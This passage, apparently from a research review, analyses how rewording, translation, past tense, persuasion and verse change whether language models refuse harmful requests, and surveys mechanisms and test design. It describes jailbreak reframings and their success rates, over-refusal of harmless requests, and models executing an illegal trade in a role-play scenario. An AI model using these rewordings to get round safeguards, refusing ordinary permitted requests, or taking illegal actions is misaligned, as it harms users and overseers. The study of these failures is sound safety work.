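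Changes in meaning explain little of the result. The judge found the meaning intact for 92 to 94 percent of the paraphrases, translations and mixed sentences, and for 82 percent of the indirect questions. Excluding the rewordings that changed the meaning lowers Gemini 2.5 Pro's union rate only to 25.9 percent and doesn't change the rates for GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.

A more serious limit is that three of the four variants went through the same translation software, and two of them contain Chinese. Only the paraphrase resembles how an English speaker would reword a request. It changed the average unsafe rate by less than two points for four of the models and lowered DeepSeek-V3's by five. Zhou and colleagues don't say how many individual requests flipped under the paraphrase alone, which would be the most useful figure. They do show that translation isn't the only cause, since the indirect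 questions alone exposed another 4.1 percent of requests with GPT-4o-mini, 4.6 percent with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.1 percent with DeepSeek-V3.

### Variants of requests that a model had refused

Heverin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, used 66 harmful requests that GPT-4.1 had refused and 65 that GPT-4o had refused, including requests for ransom notes, keyloggers (programs that record what somebody types) and other malware. Heverin tried 25 variants of each request, 3,274 runs in all, and sorted the replies by hand into refusal, partial compliance and full compliance.

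GPT-4o refused 95.6 percent of the variants and GPT-4.1 refused 94.7 percent. For 27.7 percent of the requests, though, GPT-4o complied at least partly with one or more variants, and for GPT-4.1 the figure was 31.8 percent. Heverin concludes that tests with a single prompt overestimate safety.

Some of this follows from the number of tries. If every variant had the same 4.4 percent chance of an escape, which is GPT-4o's average, 25 variants would produce at least one escape for 67 percent of the requests, but only 18 of the 65 had one. Those 18 averaged about four escapes each, and GPT-4o refused the other 47 in all 25 variants, so it would be just as accurate to say that most of the refusals were solid and a minority were weak.

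Heverin selected only requests that the model had refused, but doesn't report running them again unchanged. A request that the model refuses nine times in ten would usually pass that check, then produce two or three escapes in 25 identical tries. Some of the escapes may therefore have nothing to do with the wording.

The kind of content requested seemed to matter more than the wording. GPT-4o failed to refuse requests for ransom notes in 16 percent of runs, and GPT-4.1 in 24 percent. For keyloggers the rates were 6.7 and 9.3 percent, and both models always refused requests for malware code. The style of the variant was only weakly associated with the outcome. Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, was below 0.09 for both models. The difference between kinds of request is plausible, since a ransom note is short, ordinary prose and doesn't look as obviously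 dangerous as code. But Heverin doesn't say how many requests of each kind there were, and the percentages are consistent with a single request for a ransom note and three for keyloggers. If there were that few, one or two unusual requests could account for the whole difference.

The variants also often changed what the user was asking for. Two of Heverin's five styles request something milder. One adds limits, such as asking for a high-level or non-operational description, and the other asks for concepts instead of procedures. If a model refuses to write a keylogger but explains in general terms how keyloggers work, its answer may be appropriate, yet Heverin's definitions could count it as an escape. The other three styles give the model a role, make the request hypothetical, or change how much detail it asks for. None of the five is plain rewording, so Heverin's results are better evidence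 about reframing than about rewording.

There is less evidence on behaviours other than refusal. In mid-2026 a small group spent five days testing whether rewording affects honesty, persuasion and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in 14 models. They applied 26 variations to seven prompts, running each variant four times and each original twenty times. Most of the results were noise. The same variation had different effects on different models and behaviours, and there was no clear sign that more capable models were more consistent. In the sycophancy test, almost all the models' answers varied more between wordings than between repeats of the same wording. Hypothetical questions also made the models more sycophantic, mainly the weaker ones. With only two or three prompts per behaviour, these sycophancy results are weak evidence at best. Without the repeats, the group could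 easily have mistaken much of the noise for effects of wording.

### Figures for the newest models

Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Heverin tested any of the strongest models of 2026. The main public evidence on those models comes from system cards, the reports on capabilities and safety tests that AI companies publish with their major models.

Failures have become rare on Anthropic's standard tests. The company's *Claude 4.1 System Card*, from August 2025, reports that Claude Opus 4.1 responded harmlessly to 98.76 percent of requests that violate its usage policy, up from 97.27 percent for Opus 4. The next version, Opus 4.5, reached 99.78 percent. *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety*, a commentary on that model's card, calls the test saturated, meaning that scores are too close to the maximum to distinguish models. It considers refusals of harmless requests a better test, and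 reports that Opus 4.5 refused 0.23 percent of them, compared with 0.05 percent for Sonnet 4.5. For Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, *Claude Opus 4.6*, by the blogger thezvi, reports a refusal rate of 0.04 percent on harmless requests with rich context, which may not be the same test.

If averages this low held for every wording, they would limit what rewording can do. A union rate can't exceed the sum of the rates for the single wordings, so if each of five wordings got an unsafe reply 0.22 percent of the time, the union rate would be at most 1.1 percent, far below anything Zhou and colleagues found. But Anthropic's figure applies to the wordings in its own tests. One would need to test paraphrases and translations of the same requests to learn whether they fail as rarely.

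Some of the 2026 cards describe a trade-off between answering harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. In cyber-related tests of its coding product, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. For Opus 5, released in July, Anthropic reports high rates of harmless responses and over-refusal rates among the lowest of any recent model. Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on Anthropic's website, where the system prompt contains safety instructions, than through the API without a system prompt.

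A refusal may also come from a classifier that checks the conversation rather than from the model. Anthropic says its classifiers for Fable 5.1, released in September, will continue to block some harmless or borderline uses out of caution. A person testing the finished product can't easily tell whether a new wording changed the model's output or the classifier's.

OpenAI tests its models more directly against changing attacks. For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it assembled a fixed set of prompts that other models had written to get round the refusals of earlier GPT models. Half of them came from an attacker model that had played no part in producing Astra's training data, so Astra was less likely to pass by having learned that attacker's habits. All these tests ran without the finished product's classifiers and other safeguards.

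OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in the company's set of attempts to get round cybersecurity refusals, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Tests of this kind are deliberately hard, so neither figure is an estimate of refusal rates in ordinary use.

Astra's card also describes attackers that converse with the model and adjust their strategy to its replies. When an attacker is allowed *n* attempts, OpenAI counts the model as successful only if it avoids unsafe help in all of them. This is like a union rate, but over attempts instead of wordings. The attempts also differ in tactics and in the preceding conversation, so the result can't show the effect of rewording alone.

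These company figures show that the newest models refuse much more reliably on average, so fewer requests probably flip between refusal and compliance than in the study by Zhou and colleagues. How many fewer is unknown, because none of the figures compares the same request in several ordinary wordings, with repeats of the original as a control.

Other parts of the prompt can matter more than how the user words the request. In *PsychoSafe* (2026), researchers gave Qwen3.5-27B, an open model from Alibaba, a system prompt about how to refuse. On *XSTest*, its refusals of unsafe prompts rose from 59.0 to 78.5 percent, and its refusals of safe ones from 13.2 to 24.0 percent. No variant in the study by Zhou and colleagues changed a model's average refusal rate by more than 13 points, though the models and prompts were different. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*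 (2026) finds that access to a tool also changes how models go from recognising harm to refusing, and that much of this change occurs before anyone instructs the model to use the tool.

### Small average effects and frequent flips

The results of Zhou and colleagues can sound contradictory, since most variants barely changed the average and yet many requests changed label. The arithmetic is simple. Suppose that a new wording of *n* requests makes *b* of them go from safe to unsafe and *c* go from unsafe to safe. Then:

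change in the average = (b − c) / n

share of requests that flip = (b + c) / n

For GPT-4o-mini in Chinese, *b* was 24 and *c* was 2, so 26 of the 370 requests flipped, or 7 percent, and the average rose by 5.9 points. If 13 had flipped in each direction, the average would not have changed. The median number of flips across all twenty comparisons was also 26, but in most of the others the two directions came closer to cancelling out.

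A request that becomes unsafe in one variant raises the union rate, and requests that become safe in that variant don't offset the increase, because they already failed in the canonical wording. Gemini 2.5 Pro could therefore look safer in most variants taken one at a time but much less safe when all of them are counted together.

Whether these models are "highly sensitive" to wording depends on the purpose of the test. A company that wants to know how often its model gives harmful help across many users would find the effect small, because no variant raised any model's unsafe rate by more than 6 points, and only one raised it by more than 2. The effect matters more to someone worried about a persistent user. On DeepSeek-V3, a person who tried all five wordings would have got unsafe help with about a third more requests than with the canonical wording alone, and on GPT-4o with more than twice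 as many. Even so, most requests got the same refusal decision in every wording, from about 61 percent with Gemini 2.5 Pro to over 80 percent with the GPT models.

Comparisons between models are less reliable than either of these uses suggests. DeepSeek-V3 had the highest unsafe rate of the five models in the canonical wording, but the second lowest for indirect questions, which DeepSeek-V3 itself had written. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash had nearly equal unsafe rates in the canonical wording (14.9 and 15.1 percent), but Pro's union rate was clearly worse (27.8 percent, compared with 20.5 for Flash).

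## Why a change of wording can change the answer

Recent models make the same refusal decision on most requests however they are worded, but rewording changes the decision for a minority. An explanation of wording sensitivity has to account for both findings. Researchers have proposed several explanations, which overlap and may all be partly true. Most of the evidence about what happens inside a model comes from small open models, because outsiders can't inspect the internal states of Claude or GPT.

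### Gaps in training and competing aims

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two explanations that later work still uses. The first, mismatched generalization, is that general training teaches a model to read many languages, formats and styles, while safety training covers a much narrower range of text. The model can therefore understand and answer some prompts that resemble nothing it learned to refuse. The second, competing objectives, is that developers train one model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can make these aims conflict.

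Wei and colleagues built prompts from both ideas and got GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 to answer many requests they were supposed to refuse. In one control, they reversed what a set of added instructions asked for, and the harmful answers disappeared, so extra text alone wasn't enough. Still, a successful attack is fairly weak evidence for the theory that inspired it, since other theories might predict the same success. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests mismatched generalization by combining techniques that a model resists individually, and reports results that support it.

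Mismatched generalization predicts more failures as a prompt moves away from the text used in safety training, so a tester should vary language, format and style. The prediction does poorly on the translations Zhou and colleagues tried, where Chinese raised unsafe compliance for GPT-4o-mini but roughly halved it for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Chinese is a common language, so this isn't a severe test. The theory also predicts little about an ordinary English paraphrase, which presumably looks much like the safety-training data. Competing objectives suggests varying the instructions that accompany a request, and applying the same instructions to harmless requests as a control.

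### Words that stand in for meaning

A model may also learn to refuse certain words instead of certain requests. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) explains how this could happen. If words like "exploit" nearly always occur with refusals in the training data, the model can easily use them to predict when to refuse. Once it relies on them, it makes few errors, so training does little to teach it the harder distinction between harmful and harmless meanings. The paper supports this argument with a simplified mathematical model, so the mechanism is plausible rather than demonstrated.

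There is better evidence that single words matter. Zhang and colleagues added one harm-related word, unrelated to the request, to harmful prompts that eight open models had answered. Refusals rose by 10 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model. In harmless prompts that the models tended to refuse, replacing one influential word with a synonym lowered refusals by 3 to 28 points. Replacing an unimportant word changed refusals by at most 2 points, so editing alone doesn't explain the drop.

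A tester's intuition may be a poor guide to which words matter. Zhang and colleagues hand-picked 24 words they expected to lower refusals, but no class of these words did. The influential words also differed between models.

*Refuse without Refusal*, from September 2026, examines whether such associations come from the answers used in safety training. The researchers took four open models that had no instruction training, including Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and trained each on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 harmful requests with safe answers. They kept the requests the same and varied whether the answers contained a stock refusal phrase, a reason for refusing, or both.

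The table shows the percentage of prompts each model then answered. The harmless prompts are the safe ones from *XSTest*, and the harmful ones are from the MaliciousInstruct benchmark.

| Safety answers in training | Llama, harmless | Llama, harmful | Mistral, harmless | Mistral, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrase and reason | 39 | 2 | 49 | 0 |
| Refusal phrase only | 48 | 2 | 56 | 1 |
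| Reason only | 71 | 6 | 75 | 6 |
| Reason that names the requested act | 80 | 5 | 83 | 8 |

Leaving out the phrase greatly reduced false refusals. *Refuse without Refusal* describes safety as comparable, which is fair for AdvBench and four collections of jailbreak-style prompts, but the table shows a small increase in harmful answers. Moving the phrase from the start of the answer to the end also helped, raising the share of harmless prompts that Llama answered from 39 to 60 percent.

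The phrase doesn't have to express refusal. When the researchers put "Thank you for asking!" before every reason, Llama answered only 44 percent of the harmless prompts. Using fifteen different refusal phrases instead of one raised the figure to 55 percent, still below the 71 percent for reasons alone. A fixed opening seems to make it easier for the model to link one response to a superficial feature of the prompt.

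In the most direct test of this idea, the researchers used the refusal phrase only for training requests that contained a particular word, such as "shoot". The model then answered 72 percent of harmless questions containing "shoot", compared with 88 percent for the model trained on reasons alone. The two models answered questions about killing or stealing at nearly the same rate. The result for "money" is less convincing. Compliance on questions containing "money" fell from 60 to 36 percent, but it also fell to 42 percent when the researchers attached the phrase to any of the other words. With 50 questions per word, the difference between 42 and 36 percent is three questions.

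These experiments show that a refusal phrase can cause false refusals in small models with little safety training, but not how many false refusals it causes in commercial models. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that of the 144 GPT-4o refusals that gave no reason, 72 percent were identical, while newer models gave more varied refusals with reasons. If fixed phrases are an important cause of false refusals, newer models' refusals should depend less on individual words. A tester can check this by replacing loaded words with neutral ones in harmful requests and by including loaded words in harmless requests.

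### The first words of the reply

A small change in the prompt can have a large effect if it changes how the reply begins. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that Llama-2-7B without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6 percent of 330 harmful requests. When they made its replies begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1 percent. The model could already continue a refusal once it had begun, so safety training could achieve much of its effect by making refusals more likely to start.

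To see whether it does, Qi and colleagues compared models before and after such training, using the text of harmful answers. At each position *k* in an answer they calculated the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

D(k) = Σ p(w) log [p(w) / q(w)]

Here *p(w)* is the trained model's probability for the next token *w*, *q(w)* is the original model's, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. The divergence was much larger for the first few tokens than for later ones. Safety training had changed how these models began their replies much more than how they continued a harmful answer.

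*Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) gives two reasons for this pattern. People usually refuse at the start of a reply, so refusals in the training examples appear there too. Training methods also penalise large changes to the model, and changing a few early tokens can redirect the rest of the reply with only a small change. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) and *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) add that the training itself makes most of its adjustments at early positions.

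An invented example shows how this could produce both stable refusals and flips. Suppose a reply can begin only with "Sorry" or "Sure", and the model's score for "Sorry" is higher by 0.2. A new wording shifts the difference by 0.4 towards "Sure". At temperature 1, the probability of "Sorry" falls from 55 to 45 percent, and at temperature zero the model switches from always refusing to always helping. If the score for "Sorry" had been higher by 4, the same shift would lower its probability only from 98 to 97 percent, and at temperature zero the model would still always refuse. Flips should therefore be most common among requests the model was already close to answering. Testers can find these requests by sampling the original wording several times before they change it.

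Reasoning models complicate this account because they write out a chain of thought before the reply. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) gave 1,946 prompts to four open reasoning models. They generated five chains of thought for each prompt and five replies from each chain. Replies that followed the same chain varied much less than replies to the same prompt overall, which means that much of the decision happened during the reasoning.

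Models differed in how early their reasoning settled whether they would comply. Yamaguchi and colleagues looked more closely at 32 prompts per model for which the reasoning clearly determined the outcome. In a small Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, the first few sentences of reasoning usually settled it. For one request, two opening sentences with almost the same meaning led to no compliance in one case and nearly complete compliance in the other. In OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome was settled more gradually. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports that some poorly protected models keep a strong internal signal to refuse until the last few tokens of their reasoning and then lose it.

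Training can also change where in its output a model decides whether to refuse. *ShallowDefend* (2026) has a model write an assessment of the conversation before deciding, and finds that the effect of training then spreads across the assessment instead of concentrating in the first few tokens. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cautions that the evidence for shallow safety training comes from selected models and settings. Shallow training seems to be a strong explanation for older chat models without reasoning, but it may not apply to a new reasoning model.

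### Harm without refusal, and refusal without harm

A model might refuse a harmless request because it mistakes the request for a harmful one, or it might refuse even though it represents the request as harmless. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found evidence of the second case in three small open models from the Llama and Qwen families.

They examined hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes at each token. At the last token of the user's text, the states tended to group by whether the request was harmful, even when the model went on to refuse a harmless request or answer a harmful one. A few tokens later, after the markers that end the user's turn, the states grouped by whether the model would refuse.

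To test whether these states had different effects, the researchers calculated a harmfulness direction, the average state for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones. They calculated a refusal direction in a similar way from refused and accepted requests. Then they asked the model whether a harmless request could cause harm, with "Certainly" and "No" as the possible answers. A stronger judgement of harm should make the model answer "Certainly", while a stronger tendency to refuse should make it answer "No". Adding the harmfulness direction to the model's states tended to change its answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

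*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found the same separation in five model families. In successful attacks, giving the model a persona weakened the refusal signal but left the harm signal in place, while rewriting the request weakened the harm signal. Disguising the request as code weakened both. With personas and rewriting, strong signs of harm returned while the model wrote its answer, apparently too late to stop it.

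Chua and colleagues conclude that successful attacks suppress the refusal signal before the reply begins, but the rewritten prompts activated that signal and still got harmful answers. Evidently, the signal alone doesn't determine whether the model refuses. The rewritten prompts also came from an automated attack, so ordinary paraphrases may affect the two signals differently.

Models may refuse requests based on a fairly narrow sense of harm. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, swapped parts of the internal states between matched requests in OLMo-3, an open 7-billion-parameter model. The model's refusals depended on a simple harm signal, while its moral judgements used broader information. Rewording a request could therefore weaken the harm signal without changing the model's judgement that the act is wrong. However, this causal result comes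 from one model and 42 pairs of requests, and the same method suggested that Llama's refusals do use broader moral information.

Some harmful requests remain recognisable in almost any wording. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) describes rewriting harmful prompts to draw other kinds of refusal, such as a request for more context. Two of the three rewrites had no measurable effect. The paper suggests that an evidently harmful request draws a safety refusal however it is phrased, which would help explain why rewording doesn't change the answer to most requests.

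The distinction matters for repairing a model. A model that misses the harm in a new wording needs better safety data, while in one that still represents the harm but doesn't refuse, the link between representing harm and refusing needs repair. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out that testers can't distinguish these cases by refusal rates. A model's written reasoning may help. *HarmThoughts* (2026) uses separate labels for reasoning that acknowledges a duty to refuse but overrides it and reasoning that reinterprets the request as acceptable. A tester without access to internal states can also ask the model, in a separate conversation, how harmful each wording is.

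### Whether models can predict their refusals

In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) asked four models to predict whether they would refuse 300 requests on sensitive topics, each with two paraphrases. Gondil then sent each request to the same model in a fresh conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted its behaviour correctly 95.7 percent of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 93.0 percent, GPT-5.2 88.9 percent and Llama 3.1 405B 80.0 percent.

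Accuracy alone can mislead if a model refuses nearly everything, so Gondil also calculated a measure of sensitivity:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of actual refusals that the model predicted, and the false alarm rate is the share of compliant replies for which it wrongly predicted refusal. The function *z* converts each rate to a position on a normal curve. GPT-5.2 had the lowest overall d′, 2.4, which would mean 88 percent hits and 12 percent false alarms if it had no bias towards either prediction. For requests it usually answered but sometimes refused, its d′ was 0.5, equivalent to about 60 percent hits and 40 percent false alarms.

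When a request's three wordings produced mixed outcomes, the four models predicted their own behaviour correctly between 56 and 79 percent of the time. These scores are weak evidence of poor self-knowledge, because mixed outcomes across three wordings always split two to one, so always predicting the more common outcome would be right only about 67 percent of the time. Gondil acknowledges that variable behaviour is inherently hard to predict.

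The small number of results per request also undermines Gondil's conclusion that true ambiguity is rare. Gondil bases this on finding almost no requests with refusal rates between 40 and 60 percent. With three results, the possible rates are 0, 33, 67 and 100 percent, so the design almost excludes that range.

Prediction errors were most common on requests that Gondil had labelled "likely harmful", not on those labelled "borderline". Models answered almost all the borderline requests but refused 57 percent of the likely harmful ones, so a tester should locate the refusal boundary from the model's replies rather than from the labels. In most of the errors on likely harmful requests, the model predicted that it would refuse and then complied, which fits the idea that a model can represent harm without refusing. For some models, confidence ratings were not a reliable warning of error. GPT-5.2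 gave its highest confidence rating to 80 percent of its wrong predictions.

### When a published prompt becomes a special case

A model may respond unusually to one text because that text, or something like it, was in its training data. *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Training Data*, from the Aithos Foundation, examines a scenario about insider trading that researchers published in November 2023. Aithos wrote 200 variants meant to keep the scenario's meaning, half of them close to the original length and the rest much shorter or much longer. It gave each prompt to each model 100 times. The violation rate was the share of runs in which the model carried out the illegal trade.

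Claude Sonnet 4 never produced a violation, whatever the wording. Llama 2 produced more violations as prompts got longer, and the published prompt didn't stand out from others of its length. For Claude Haiku 3, Qwen 2 and two Mistral models, violations were most common around the published prompt and less common for much shorter or longer prompts.

The newer Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3 had sharper peaks. Qwen 3 violated the rule in about 31 percent of runs with the published prompt and at a similar rate with variants of about the same length. Its violation rate was close to zero on much shorter variants and very low on much longer ones. Llama 3.3 violated the rule in over 85 percent of runs with the published prompt and almost never with much shorter variants. Its results on longer variants were mixed.

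Aithos suggests that exposure to the published prompt during training may have created these weak spots, but the study doesn't establish this. Some older models also did worst near the published wording, although their training data predates it. For those models, Aithos suggests that the original happens to combine features that encourage violations. That explanation is reasonable, and it could also apply to the newer models. Researchers who publish a scenario to demonstrate bad behaviour are also likely to choose a version that produces it, so rewrites would tend to produce less of it even if the original were in no model's training data. A better test would compare published and unpublished prompts that were equally effective on models trained before publication.

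Whatever the cause, a tester using a well-known prompt should include near and distant variants of it and vary length separately from vocabulary. Keeping some prompts private also helps. However, the Aithos results are about a model's actions in a role-played job and may not carry over to direct requests for harmful information.

### When the answer should change

Some sensitivity to wording is correct, because wording is evidence of what a person wants and why. Take the question "How do I get into a locked house?" Many people who ask it have lost their keys. Adding "without getting caught" makes an innocent purpose less likely. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

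new odds of a harmful purpose = old odds × P(wording | harmful purpose) / P(wording | harmless purpose)

Suppose that 1 in 100 people asking the question plan a burglary, and that they are 20 times as likely as the others to add those words. The added words then raise the probability that the person plans a burglary from 1 percent to about 17 percent (odds of 20 to 99). A model that answers the first question and declines the second has responded sensibly to new information. Zhang and colleagues found that deleting phrases of this kind lowered refusals by 4 to 50 percentage points, and they rightly say the deletion changes the request.

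"How do I inflate a balloon?" and "How do I blow up a balloon?" are both natural questions from someone preparing a party, and neither is noticeably more likely to come from someone planning harm. The ratio is close to 1, so the answer shouldn't change. In an example from *Refuse without Refusal*, Llama-3.1-8B refused the "blow up" question after training on refusal phrases and reasons. After training on reasons alone, it gave instructions for the balloon but still declined to explain how to blow up a house.

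*Intent Laundering* argues that people with bad intentions rarely state them openly. This limits how well evidence of purpose works as a safeguard. A model can reasonably let the stated purpose decide its answer when the information is mostly useful for harmless things, as with the locked house. But if the information would be too dangerous to give to anyone who asked, a model that refuses the incriminating version but answers the neutral one has still failed.

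## Choosing which requests and which wordings to test

A test of wording is a grid in which each row is a request and each column is a wording. The tester fills every cell with one or more replies from the target model. The test can find a failure only if the grid includes both the request and the wording that produce it. If Heverin had tried only requests for malware code, for example, the 25 variants would have produced no failures, because both GPT models refused those requests every time.

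### The rows: which requests

Public collections of harmful requests cover some harms much better than others. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) sorted ten such collections into 44 categories and found about three times as many requests about fraud as about self-harm. The benchmark itself has ten requests in each category, 440 in all.

A benchmark's overall score depends on its mix of categories, because models refuse some categories far more often than others. Xie and colleagues tested 56 models and found that, on average, they helped with only about one in ten requests involving harassment, sexual crimes or child-related crimes, while most gave legal advice freely. Adding legal questions to a benchmark would therefore make nearly every model look less safe, though many companies are happy for their models to answer them. It's better to choose the categories from the product's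 policy and report a rate for each.

Within a category, the requests should differ in severity. Gondil wrote requests on ten topics at five levels of harm, from educational questions to AdvBench's blatant requests, each in three wordings. GPT-5.2 refused some wordings and answered others for 75 of the 300 requests, compared with 32 to 38 for the two Claude models and 18 for Llama. Some of these mixed results are probably due to chance, since each model replied only once to each wording. Still, a test limited to blatant requests would probably miss most of them. Because Gondil's labels were a poor guide to where refusals begin, a tester should run the plain wordings first to find that point, then add requests around it. For borderline requests, somebody also has to decide in advance what the right response is.

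Refusals also depend on the kind of output requested. GPT-4o answered most of SORRY-Bench's requests for advice on adult content but refused every request to write sexually explicit material. The topics are close, but the refused requests were for finished text rather than information. For each harm, a grid should include several kinds of output, such as an explanation, a message, a plan and a piece of code.

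Each harmful request also needs a harmless twin, a similar request that the model should answer. *XSTest* is the best example to follow for writing twins. Röttger and colleagues began with ten types of safe prompts, including ones that use words with two meanings or figures of speech, and ones that ask about definitions, historical events or violence in video games. They made the smallest edit that would turn each prompt into an unsafe one. A tester who already has the harmful request can do the reverse, making the smallest edit that turns it into a safe one.

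Using all ten types is worthwhile because models fail on different ones. GPT-4 answered every safe prompt containing a word with two meanings but fully refused 52 percent of those asking for private details of fictional characters. Llama 2, with its original system prompt, had the most trouble with prompts set in safe contexts, such as video games, and fully refused 24 of those 25 prompts.

*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) automated the search for harmless prompts that look harmful. Mixtral, an open model with few safety restrictions, wrote harmful prompts and then rewrote each as five prompts that should be safe but might still provoke a refusal. Three other models voted on whether each rewrite was harmless. This produced 80,000 harmless prompts, including a hard subset of about 1,000 that several leading models had refused, and 600 harmful prompts for comparison. Across 32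 models, the rank correlation between refusing the harmful prompts and refusing the hard harmless ones was 0.89, so models that refused more of the harmful prompts also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones.

In a check against expert labels, the voting models wrongly passed 16 percent of harmful prompts. Cui and colleagues therefore estimate that about 1.8 percent of the prompts that pass are harmful, or about 1,400 of the 80,000. The hard subset probably has a higher share of these mistakes, because its prompts were chosen for being refused by models. Anyone who uses that subset should read the prompts first, or a correct refusal may be counted as an error.

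The safe requests in *XSTest* are still useful for testing if they are reworded. When Zhou and colleagues reworded them, every model they tested refused some that it had previously answered. Cui and colleagues consider *XSTest* too easy for newer models because Llama-3-70B answers nearly all its safe prompts, which is a fair criticism of the published wordings.

### The columns: tense, style and spelling

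In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) gave the best-known demonstration that a small grammatical change can affect whether a model refuses. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite the 100 harmful requests in JBB-Behaviors as questions about the past, in the way that "How do I make bread?" becomes "How did people make bread?" GPT-4o gave unsafe help with 1 percent of the direct requests, 57 percent when tested with one past-tense version of each, and 88 percent when any of 20 versions could succeed. The 57 percent is the fairer comparison because it comes from a single try.

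Some of the effect may come from the past tense slightly changing what a request means. With OpenAI's o1 models, the attack succeeded on about 80 percent of requests according to the judge, but Andriushchenko and Flammarion note that many of the answers were generic and less useful to an attacker. The rewrites also worked better on requests for general knowledge than on requests for specific content, such as a poem glorifying a particular event.

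Future-tense versions succeeded on 61 percent of requests with GPT-4o. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they succeeded on only 5 percent, compared with 53 percent for past-tense versions, so tense itself seems to have mattered a great deal for Claude. For GPT-4o, much of the effect may come from something the past-tense and future-tense versions share, such as asking about people in general.

These figures are dated, and developers can easily train against this change in wording. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on past-tense versions of half the requests, paired with refusals and mixed with ordinary conversations. When refusals made up 5 percent of the mix, the attack no longer worked on the other half of the requests. However, the model's refusal rate on harmless look-alikes rose from 3 to 22 percent. A current model may refuse past-tense requests only because its developers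 trained on them, so harmless look-alikes need testing in the past tense too.

*SORRY-Bench* covers many more kinds of wording. Xie and colleagues rewrote all 440 requests in 20 ways and tested them on eight models from 2024 or earlier. The table shows how many percentage points each change added to the share of requests a model helped with. GPT-4o helped with 30 percent of the original requests.

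| Change to the request | Range across eight models | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Question instead of command | −13 to +2 | +2 |
| Slang | −11 to +12 | +12 |
| Uncommon dialect | −4 to +14 | +14 |
| Misspellings | −2 to +12 | +5 |
| Technical terms | +8 to +19 | +19 |
| Role play | −4 to +30 | +5 |
| Five kinds of persuasion | 0 to +67 | +52 to +65 |
| Chinese or French | −3 to +15 | +2 |
| Malayalam, Tamil or Marathi | −58 to +60 | −4 to +1 |
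| Four codes and ciphers | −68 to +16 | −30 to +16 |

Each prompt got only one sampled reply, so changes of a few points could be due to chance. Using technical terms is the most interesting of the ordinary rewordings because it made all eight models more compliant. Technical terms may replace the loaded words that trigger refusals, which fits the evidence from Zhang and colleagues about synonyms. They may also make the user sound like a professional, which would change more than the wording.

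A model's compliance can fall sharply in the table without the model becoming safer, because Xie and colleagues counted nonsense as refusal. Most of the models couldn't read the codes and ciphers, and the older ones produced little of use in Malayalam or Tamil. A column is informative only if the model answers matching harmless requests in the same wording.

Style can have a much larger effect than any of these ordinary rewordings. For *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) had DeepSeek-R1 turn each of the 1,200 harmful prompts in AILuminate, a benchmark with 12 categories of harm, into verse. They sent both versions to 25 models. The models' responses were unsafe 8 percent of the time for prose and 43 percent of the time for verse.

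| Developer | Unsafe in prose (%) | Unsafe in verse (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 9.9 | 72.0 |
| Google | 8.9 | 65.8 |
| Meta | 8.3 | 46.5 |
| xAI | 11.9 | 35.0 |
| OpenAI | 1.8 | 8.7 |
| Anthropic | 2.1 | 5.2 |

The strongest argument for a style column comes from comparing two models. Qwen3-Max and Claude Haiku 4.5 had similar unsafe rates in prose, at 2.9 and 2.3 percent. In verse, Qwen3-Max's rate rose to 55.4 percent, while Claude's fell to 0.6 percent.

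The size of the average effect is less certain. The rewriting prompt asked for imagery and metaphor and included five of the researchers' own adversarial poems as style examples, so the result doesn't reflect rhyme or metre alone. The researchers checked that each poem stayed in the same category of harm, which is a looser test than checking that it made the same request. They counted compliant engagement with a harmful request as unsafe even when the reply gave no usable instructions, so a model could fail by playing along with a poem. *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs* (2025) also notes that the verse study was a preprint that had not yet been peer reviewed. These limitations could not easily produce a gap of 50 points between two models that did equally well in prose, but they make 43 percent a shaky estimate of how often verse yields real help. The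 study didn't include harmless requests in verse or any of the strongest models of 2026.

### Language

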